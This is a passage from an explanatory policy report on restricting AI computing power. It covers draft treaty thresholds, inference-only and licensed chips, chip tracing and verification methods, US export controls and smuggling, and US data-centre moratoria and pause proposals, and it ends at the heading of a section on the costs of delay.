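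Later proposals spell out more of the procedure. Under Plan A, as Gan summarises it, the United States and China would each declare their computing power. Inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centres, all training would happen in audited clusters, and each country would open its research to the other.

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with three sets of rules for training runs.

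| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers submit all code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

For further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10²³ FLOP. People could go on using the models that already exist.

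A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is very low, at a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4 and only slightly more than Meta used in 2023 for its largest Llama 2 model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a numerical limit. The most permissive of these, including Anthony Aguirre's, would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. A low limit leaves more room for algorithms to improve before a permitted run becomes dangerous, but it also stops far more harmless work.

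To enforce these rules, the coalition would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 chips would take about five years to do 10²⁴ FLOP, too long for most people who wanted to break the ban on large runs. But they would pass 10²² FLOP, the point at which a developer needs approval, in 18 days, and reach the limit for further training of an existing model in six months. The cap on unmonitored clusters would therefore help enforce the ban on large runs much more than the rules on smaller ones.

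Scher and colleagues argue that enforcement requires finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones. Production is growing so fast that existing chips will soon be a small share of the total, but there would still be enough of them to train a dangerous model. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would satisfy anyone, since each country would assume the other was hiding chips.

Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but many governments do not recognise it as a state. The draft's solution is modelled on nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

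The draft also handles falling thresholds better than a fixed law would, because the head of the coalition's technical body could lower a limit immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both accepted it.

Inspection cannot stop a government that openly breaks the agreement. Scher and colleagues propose that the coalition respond with sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt that government's AI project. They concede that leaving chips in place gives the coalition less time to respond, a problem that grows as compute accumulates. If the coalition scrapped the chips and the chip factories instead, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people would not lose the AI services they already use.

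### Chips that can only run approved models

The chips in MIRI's plan could still train new models, so inspectors would have to keep watching them. David Krueger and his co-authors instead propose inference-only chips, which could run existing models but not train new ones. Krueger calls this plan a "hardwired" pause and argues that even a stolen or smuggled chip of this kind could not help anyone build a more capable model.

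One way to make such a chip is to build the model into the circuit, as the start-up Taalas has done with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. According to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026), the chip produces nearly 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, about 48 times as many as Nvidia's processors, and the chipmaker AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy the company. Customers can make small additions to the model, but to run a different one they have to buy a different chip. This is a serious commercial drawback while companies release new models every few months, but it would matter much less during a pause. It could still be a problem if someone discovered a dangerous flaw in a model after millions of chips had left the factory.

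The Taalas chip is also a long way from running a leading model. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, roughly 60 times as much as those of Llama 3.1 8B in their usual format. Larger models would have to be spread over many chips.

A manufacturer could instead make a chip that runs only models digitally signed by a regulator. The owner could switch to a newly approved model without replacing the hardware. But anyone who defeated the signature check might then have an ordinary AI chip, whereas nobody can retrain weights that are built into a chip's wiring.

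The market is already starting to separate training chips from inference chips. Huxiu's *AI推理芯片市场碎片化* (2026), a Chinese report on inference chips, describes how Google designed one version of its latest AI chip for training and another for inference. This makes Krueger's plan look more practical, but a commercial inference chip is just better at inference. It does much the same arithmetic as a training chip, and its owner could probably use it for training at a lower speed.

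The harder problem is that training can involve inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the developer then adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that worked. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the computing. Inference-only chips could produce them, while a smaller number of hidden training chips adjusted the weights. Krueger's plan would reduce this risk by restricting which models the inference-only chips could run, but an approved model's answers can still help train another model.

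Models that learn through use would be even harder to regulate. Most current models keep the same weights while they work, and software stores anything they "remember" as text. If a future model adjusted its own weights with every task, it would have no separate training stage. Regulators would have to forbid such models or accept that the chips running them were also training them. Ansari warns that the distinction between training and running a model may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation.

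### Finding the chips that already exist

The hardwired pause would also require governments to find today's training chips. Krueger and his co-authors estimate that governments could find and control more than 99.9 per cent of them. Researchers have traced a much smaller share so far.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. The rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of these owners, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Locating a chip is harder than identifying its owner. A separate Epoch AI survey, which covered only large sites, identified the buildings that held 15 per cent of the total.

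To reach 99.9 per cent, governments would have to find all but about 20,000 chips, which means finding roughly 49 of every 50 in the million that are unaccounted for. This may be possible in countries that cooperate, because governments have powers that Epoch AI lacks, such as demanding sales records and electricity bills. It is much less likely in a country whose government is hiding the chips.

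Even 20,000 chips could be too many. Run together, that many chips as fast as an H100 would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day and a half. In a year they could do half as much computing as the Grok 4 run. The same chips would be nearly harmless if a thousand owners had 20 each and did not work together. The size of the largest hidden cluster is therefore a better measure of the danger than an overall percentage.

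Large clusters are hard to hide because they need a lot of power and cooling. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and the cooling equipment looks out of place on such a small building. The researcher Joshua Clymer trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. In a small test, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

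These figures suggest that governments could find the data centres that train leading models. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, reaches the same conclusion, as long as training such a model still takes more than 100,000 chips. But Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They acknowledge that their estimate of what satellites can see relies on one study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

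Governments may be the most likely to hide chips. Peter Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a state expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and that many states would not want foreigners counting chips at their military bases. But a hidden stock would become less useful over time, because chips break down and the owner could not easily replace them if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to its data centre.

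Secret chip production is less of a worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a hidden fab for frontier AI chips today, because the plant would be too large and complicated. If better algorithms made simpler chips dangerous, a secret fab would become more practical, but it would still be easier to spot than the small data centres it supplied.

### Which checks are ready

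Once inspectors have found a cluster, they need to know what it is doing. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware. The table covers nine of them.

| Method | Purpose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Compare a data centre with its owner's declaration | Works now |
| Power monitoring | Find large clusters | Works now, but cannot identify AI training by itself |
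| Cloud companies' records | Show how many chips a customer used and for how long | Works now |
| Workload classification | Tell AI training from other computing | Works if the owner cooperates |
| Timing a chip's replies | Show roughly where the chip is | Near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip | Measure the size of a training run | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Check that a developer trained a model as declared | Needs research |
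| Built-in off-switch | Stop an unlicensed chip | Needs research |
| Joint approval by several governments | Prevent a run from starting without every signature | Speculative |

Workload classification uses signs such as power use and network traffic to identify what chips are being used for. In one set of tests it identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner trying to disguise the work.

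The location check depends on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the round trip. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. By delaying the reply, the owner could make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would cost under $1 million over several years. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that present export controls apply to sales and do not show where chips end up, so the same check could also help with smuggling.

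Proof of training would require a developer to save copies of the weights at intervals during a run. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the run and see whether they got the same results. Outsiders often cannot even tell what hardware a developer used. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's site and found no public indication of which chips were used to train more than 40 per cent of them.

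The idea of a licensed chip became prominent in 2024, when the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed one that would stop working without valid authorisation, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes how the circuit could work:

1. The chip generates a random number.
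2. A regulator signs the number with a secret key, which creates a licence for a fixed amount of computing.
3. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key built into its circuits. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot reuse an old licence.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops working until it receives another licence.

Petrie would put thousands of these locks on each chip, so that disabling one would achieve nothing. Even 10,000 would add less than 1 per cent to the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects that each lock would have to be larger to resist physical attack. A more serious objection is that whoever held the secret key could switch off another country's computers. Petrie and others have suggested requiring several governments to approve a licence, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

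Chips with strong built-in controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide enough use, according to an estimate cited by Ansari. If work had started in April 2026, the chips would become common sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Many people who want a restriction fear that dangerous AI will arrive sooner.

Ansari thinks these controls could be useful even if they are not tamper-proof. A company might give up trying to defeat them if cheating cost more than complying. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the controls on a single chip, but doing this to thousands would be very hard, and inspectors might find traces of the tampering. A weakness that a government had secretly planted at the factory would be more dangerous, since it could affect every chip in a production run.

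Other surveys reach a similar conclusion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found that states could "eventually" verify rules about AI, after more research. According to Ansari, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated data centre inspections as highly ready and controls on the chip itself as not ready.

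For now, enforcement would depend on inspectors, cameras and turning chips off. If a country did not trust the monitoring of a rival's chips, its inspectors could watch the owner disconnect them. This method is crude but hard to cheat. Disconnected chips can't do ordinary work, however, so the main benefit of better monitoring would be that more chips could stay in use.

### Training spread over many sites

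Inspecting large data centres would achieve less if developers could train a dangerous model on many small clusters. Developers have usually kept training chips together because the chips exchange data constantly. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately and combine their results occasionally. In 2024, contributors on several continents used one such method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, combining their results every 38 minutes.

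Training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per weight for each token of training text. Training Grok 4 took about 8,000 times as much. MIRI's draft would have required approval for the INTELLECT-1 run but would not have banned it.

Spreading out a run is much more useful for exceeding a low limit than for training a leading model. About five clusters of 16 H100s could together do 10²⁴ FLOP in a year if they lost no time to slow connections. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 2,500 such clusters, which would be hard to assemble unnoticed. Under MIRI's draft, chips that work on the same job count as one cluster, so dispersed training would still break the rules.

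Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size or asking internet companies to look for suspicious traffic. The last two would involve far more people in enforcement. Any of these measures could also fail if researchers kept improving distributed training, which is one reason MIRI's draft restricts research on it.

### How intrusive inspection would be

Max Hodak's warning about a surveillance state is much more plausible for a low limit than a high one. One estimate in Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, though it probably misses some. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors about 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, so inspecting every data centre of that size would be a large but familiar kind of job. There are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres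 big enough for 100 H100s, and millions of other commercial buildings use as much electricity. A government could not search them all, so it would have to rely on sales records, tips and informants.

Inspectors who reach a data centre may learn more than either side wants them to. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials would see the code and data for every medium-sized training run in any member country. They could not take copies off the site, but they could remember what they read. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival can also reveal secrets that weaken the inspected country.

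Rivals have sometimes accepted the risk of letting inspectors in. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors lived outside an American plant in Utah. Barnett cites the later START treaties as another precedent for intrusive inspection between countries that deeply distrusted each other. But data centres, unlike missile factories, have civilian customers, so inspectors would be close to the private data of millions of people.

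Rules on research would probably bother people more than rules on chips. Scher and colleagues think that thousands to tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and they want governments to interview them and protect whistleblowers. That is far narrower than watching the whole population, but it would still mean questioning scientists about their ideas, some of which would be hard to classify as harmless or forbidden.

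### Whether time is running out

Barnett argues that governments should prepare now if they may want to restrain AI later, because enforcement is getting harder. He lists 15 developments that could prevent enforcement and judges how hard each would be to undo. A government could reverse its refusal to admit inspectors, but gathering up chips that had spread around the world would be difficult, and making people forget a better algorithm would be almost impossible.

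Enforcement would depend most on whether a dangerous model already exists. A model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Before it exists, inspectors can concentrate on large clusters. Afterwards they must also monitor small ones, and they cannot verify that a developer has deleted every copy, because the weights fit on an ordinary hard drive. If the developer has published the weights, controls on chips come too late. Models with some risky abilities have already been published. For example, anyone can download GLM 5.3 and use it to attack the Firefox browser.

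Other factors make enforcement easier. Leading training runs have grown, which makes them easier to find, and only one company makes the lithography machines needed for the best chips. Barnett accepts that tracking new chips is much easier than tracking chips already sold. The time left to introduce controls is therefore running out faster for small clusters and older chips than for the largest runs.

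Barnett also admits that nobody can say when it will be too late, and concludes that governments should act early. A sceptic can reply that the same argument would apply in any year, whatever the evidence. This objection is stronger against an immediate halt than against Barnett's fairly modest proposals. He wants governments to require location checks on new chips, limit the export of chipmaking equipment, pay for research on monitoring and make AI companies report how many chips they have.

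He would also have small customers rent computing power from cloud companies instead of buying chips. This would keep the chips in a few large buildings where inspectors could count them, but it would give more power to the companies that own those buildings.

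## What existing restrictions on computing have done

Two large restrictions on computing power are already in force, although no government has frozen chip production or capped the size of training runs. Since October 2022 the United States has limited sales of AI chips to China, and American towns and states have begun to block new data centres. Officials wanted the chip controls to keep China behind, and most opponents of data centres wanted to protect the places where they live. Few of them were trying to make AI safer, so the results are better evidence of how restrictions work than of whether they reduce the danger from AI.

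### American controls on chips for China

A few weeks before the first controls on chip sales to China, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most advanced chips. The Commerce Department sets performance limits for chips, and anyone who wants to sell a Chinese buyer a faster one needs a licence. The rules also cover chipmaking equipment, and the government has changed them often.

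- In October 2022 it restricted chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data very quickly. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections to other chips.
- In October 2023 it rewrote the limits to catch the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic.
- In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory.
- In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a framework that would have limited chip imports by most of the world. It also covered, for the first time, the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the Trump administration rescinded the framework in May, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it.
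- In April 2025 the government required licences for the H20, which cost Nvidia billions of dollars in unsold stock. It let sales resume that summer.
- In January 2026 it relaxed the rule on the H200, a chip several times as fast as the H20. As *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) explains, officials had presumed that they would refuse a licence, but now they consider each sale to an eligible Chinese buyer separately.

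The government has also applied export law to models themselves. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, though the Fable models are on sale again. The letter affected AI use immediately, whereas chip controls take years to have much effect.

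The chip controls have probably done little to reduce the world's total compute. For most of this period Nvidia had more orders than it could fill, so chips that Chinese companies could not buy went to someone else, usually in the United States. For people who fear the most advanced AI no matter who builds it, the controls help mainly if a longer American lead makes it easier for American companies to slow down.

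### How much compute China has

The controls have clearly held down China's compute. Before they began, Nvidia had 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Domestic chips have not filled the gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

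Memory is the main reason at present. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory at 73 times Huawei's in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. By then, however, Nvidia should get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times now, so its total would be about a hundred times Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

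Researchers compare stocks of different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same computing. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total for the whole country at 2.7 million based on chip supply, smuggling and access to Western cloud services, and at 2.8 million based on how much computing Chinese AI companies seem to need. The second estimate involves a lot of guesswork, so the close agreement may be luck.

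These numbers are small by American standards but large enough to train a leading model. At 40 per cent utilisation, Horinger alone would need about six months to do as much computing as the Grok 4 training run. All 2.7 million of China's H100-equivalents, working on one job, would need five or six days, but in practice they belong to many companies, which also have customers to serve. The controls limit how many big training runs and experiments Chinese companies can do, but a single run of that size is still possible.

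### Smuggling and renting

Smuggling has replaced some of the missing chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the low end of the range would be correct only if almost every smuggled chip has already been detected. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier published a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

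Trade records suggest that one smuggling route to China runs through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though it does not prove that every unrecorded server held them. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes were buying restricted chips more or less openly. They bought at least 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of much larger contracts.

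Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is about 3 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022. Smuggling on that scale is a small problem for a policy meant to slow AI everywhere but a serious one for a policy aimed at a single buyer. It is also more than 30 times the number of chips that Krueger estimates could stay hidden under the hardwired pause, and Krueger assumes much stricter tracking than export law provides. Ansari points out that the present controls include no way to find out who uses a chip after it is sold.

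Chinese companies can also legally rent American chips through cloud services, and no rule limits this by customer. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be using between 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because cloud companies do not publish the figure. Even the low end is as large as the median estimate for smuggling, so cloud rental may be the biggest way around the restrictions.

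### What the controls did to Chinese AI

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had been about seven months behind the best American ones, on average, since 2023. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. If capability depended on compute alone, and frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, China would be about 15 months behind instead of seven. The comparison is crude, because national totals don't show how much compute goes into any one model. But it suggests that Chinese developers make up much of the shortfall by other means, such as copying published methods and training on the answers of leading models.

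Chinese companies also had good reason to use chips efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s in under two months. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats DeepSeek's models as an adjustment to the export controls, which had made AI development in China more expensive and less certain. The adjustment was smaller than it looks, because the first set of rules allowed the H800, which does the arithmetic used in AI training as fast as the H100. DeepSeek's success is therefore evidence of a badly drawn limit as well as skilled engineering. American companies also became more efficient over the same years, without controls on their chips. Barnett expects export controls to have little effect on how fast rival countries improve their algorithms, because much of that research needs only a few chips. He expects little from caps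 for the same reason.

Nobody has a good estimate of how advanced Chinese AI would be without the controls. Chinese companies might have bought fewer chips than American ones anyway, since China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. But part of that difference may come from having fewer chips to serve customers with. The strongest evidence that the controls still matter is how much China would gain if they ended. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. This is a good argument that the controls limit China's computing power, but it shows much less about how far they hold back its models.

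On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites and apps. The draft also exempts technology that companies have already published. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft would not reduce the amount of computing inside China. Like the American controls, it would limit who gets a technology rather than how much of it exists.

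### Why Americans turned against data centres

Within the United States, the restrictions began with local governments. By July 2026 at least 100 localities had approved pauses on data centres, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt a project that local people wanted. On 14 July New York became the first state to impose one. For up to a year, Governor Kathy Hochul's order stops state environmental permits for data centres that use at least 50 megawatts, enough to power roughly 50,000 H100s. Its stated purpose was to give the state time to write rules that protect the environment and the electricity grid, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New York to impose country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026).

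Most of the complaints are about the buildings. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists worries about electricity, water, land and noise, alongside hopes for jobs and tax revenue. Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship after promising an immediate moratorium. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) quotes a speech in which she complained that data centres "are guzzling up all our water, guzzling up all our electricity". She also wanted developers to hire union labour and stop using non-disclosure agreements. A data centre full of chips for training AI could meet all of these demands.

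Some of the anger is about AI itself. Brookings mentions fears that AI will take jobs and that technology companies have too much power. Another Brookings article, *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*, argues that people treat data centres as a stand-in for AI because they are its most visible part. That is plausible, since residents can vote on a nearby data centre but not on which models OpenAI trains.

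### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They favoured limits in 40 of them, either by approving a restriction or by rejecting a proposal that would have helped developers. These figures come from Ballotpedia, a non-profit election encyclopedia, as reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

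| Type of measure | Result | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Approved | 5 |
| Partial ban, including bans on large sites only | Approved | 12 |
| Six-month moratorium | Approved | 3 |
| Zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | Approved | 5 |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | Approved | 2 |
| Rezoning or other permission for data centres | Rejected | 6 |
| Non-binding statement of support | Rejected | 7 |
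| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | Rejected | 1 |

Harwood was the only result that favoured the industry. Some accounts give a larger total. *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (Huq, 2026) says that voters rejected data centres in 46 of 47 local referendums in election week, but that count includes six measures that voters decided earlier in 2026, all in favour of limits. The correct figures are 40 of 41 for 3 November and 46 of 47 for the year up to that date.

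The votes restricted less than the score implies. Only 20 of the 41 measures banned or paused construction, and nine had no legal force. Ohio alone had 21 of the 41 measures. The votes are also a poor sample of American opinion, because campaigners tend to put a measure on the ballot where a project has already angered people. Still, winning nearly every contest in states as different as Kansas and California is remarkable.

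The elections for governor may matter more. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. Developers plan 158.6 gigawatts of data centres in those states, more than half of it in Texas. Thomas expects pauses that last until new rules are ready, rather than bans. Several of the new governors will need help from legislatures, and Republicans still hold the state senate in Texas.

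### Whether moratoria reduce compute or move it

A ban in one town can send a project to the next. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a data centre that met opposition in Memphis, Tennessee. The developer moved it across the state line into Mississippi, where it would affect the air that many of the same people breathe. The institute therefore wants a national moratorium. That would stop moves between states, but companies could still build abroad, and most of the chips already come from Taiwan.

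American compute can grow a great deal over the next year or two even if every promised pause takes effect. If 158.6 gigawatts is 41 per cent of planned capacity, developers have announced about 387 gigawatts, roughly four-fifths of the country's average electricity consumption. They were never going to build all of it. Another 56.7 gigawatts is already under construction, and Thomas considers it less exposed because the promised pauses are aimed at new projects. At about a kilowatt for each H100, that could power 57 million of them, nearly three times the number of H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022. Some of that power will go to other computers, but newer AI chips also do more with each watt.

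Pauses could delay projects as well as move them, because a new site may wait years for a power connection. Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025, although this count combines cancelled projects with late ones. In July Brookings thought moratoria would neither slow the industry's national momentum nor end the demand for computing power. A later Brookings article, *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*, warned that if moratoria spread, they would slow development and strain the finances of companies that had counted on rapid growth. These views are compatible because developers can move data centres to avoid a few local pauses, but would have fewer good sites to move to if many large states paused construction at once.

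A restriction can also reduce compute by frightening investors. The Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies, fell 6.4 per cent two days after the election, and *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity* (Stock and Thornton, 2026) attributes the fall to expectations of tighter regulation. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) disagrees, because AI shares were falling in October, after the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it. If that paper is right, some of the data centres that moratoria block would have been cancelled anyway.

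MacCarthy and Klaus think a slower build-out would be good for AI companies. Each company now spends enormous sums on training because it fears a rival will pull ahead. If compute became scarcer and more expensive, they argue, all of them could spend less on training and more on inference, which brings in the revenue. People who fear more capable models would welcome that shift, but it is a hopeful guess. A company that still believed the next model would decide the race might protect its training runs and charge customers more instead. Inference also isn't necessarily harmless, since it includes running AI systems that do AI research.

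The libertarian Cato Institute calls moratoria on data centres a "misguided policy sledgehammer" that would hold back innovation without solving the underlying problems of electricity and water. From the left, Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) argues that they will not give the public control over how AI develops. Krueger thinks a moratorium on data centres is not enough without control of the chips. He seems to be right as far as AI risk is concerned, because a data-centre ban treats a building for training frontier models much like one for storing people's photographs, unless it is written to distinguish them.

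### Proposals to slow AI itself

Two bills backed by Senator Bernie Sanders show the difference between restricting buildings and restricting models. The first, which he introduced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would pause new data centres that draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or high-performance server racks. It would also pause facilities for developing or running AI at scale, and the pause would last until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law. The cooling and power tests are sensible because they identify buildings that can hold large numbers of AI chips.

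Bernie Sanders introduced the second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, with Representative Greg Casar in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Any law based on traits is open to this kind of objection, because someone has to test for the traits and decide how much of each one counts. FLOP and megawatts are worse measures of danger but much easier to check. By November, Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

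People inside the industry have proposed milder measures. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter would not itself slow development, but a later agreement would need such tools. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

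| Proposal | What it would act on | Would it limit chips or data centres? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill | Construction of large AI data centres | Yes, new data centres |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Development of advanced AI | Not its main aim |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Tools for a future slowdown | No |
| Amodei's plan | Training, testing and use in AI research | No |
| Krueger's hardwired pause | The kind of chip that factories make | Yes, training chips |

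Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would create little overhang, because at the recent rate of growth the compute used in frontier training rises by 30 to 50 per cent in that time. The wait would also give evaluators some time with a model before the model began to change the research itself. But two or three months would be far too short if they found a problem that nobody knew how to fix, and the plan would then depend on whether the government was willing to use its power to block training.

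David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes an industry controlling its own regulation, usually to keep out competitors. There is some reason for suspicion, since large companies can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than small ones, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. But training a frontier model already costs far more than a small company can pay, and a compulsory wait would hold back the leading company most. The charge would be stronger if the final rules covered smaller developers or let the leading companies choose their own evaluators, and Congress can check the bill for both.

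### How much support a slowdown has

Polls suggest that the public is more willing to slow AI than most politicians are. In a Bowling Green State University poll reported by Trapnell, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Krueger cites polling in which most Americans, including 70 per cent of Democrats, wanted American AI companies to pause until Congress acts, even with Chinese companies still competing. Agreeing to a pause is easy when a poll doesn't mention higher prices or lost services, and support might fall once people had to give something up. The local votes have the same limitation, because a town that refuses a data centre can still use AI that runs in data centres elsewhere.

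Elected officials are more cautious, especially at the national level. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) examined the public positions of the early winners. It found that 12 of 34 governors (35 per cent) supported a ban or moratorium, compared with only 61 of 393 members of Congress (16 per cent). In Congress, 23 per cent of Democrats and 3 per cent of Republicans supported one, while 78 per cent of all members supported at least some regulation.

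Voters approve local limits almost every time, but a developer can avoid one by moving to another county. A national law would be much harder to avoid, but it has far less support in Congress. The 16 per cent of members who support a pause include some who want it only in their own state or district.

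## What delay costs and who bears it

The most serious complaint behind the word "Luddite" is that slower computers would slow medical progress and economic growth, and that people would die waiting for both. Supporters of a compute restriction have to answer this even if they are right about the danger, because a restriction that prevented a disaster could still lead to a great many deaths.

### The case for hurrying

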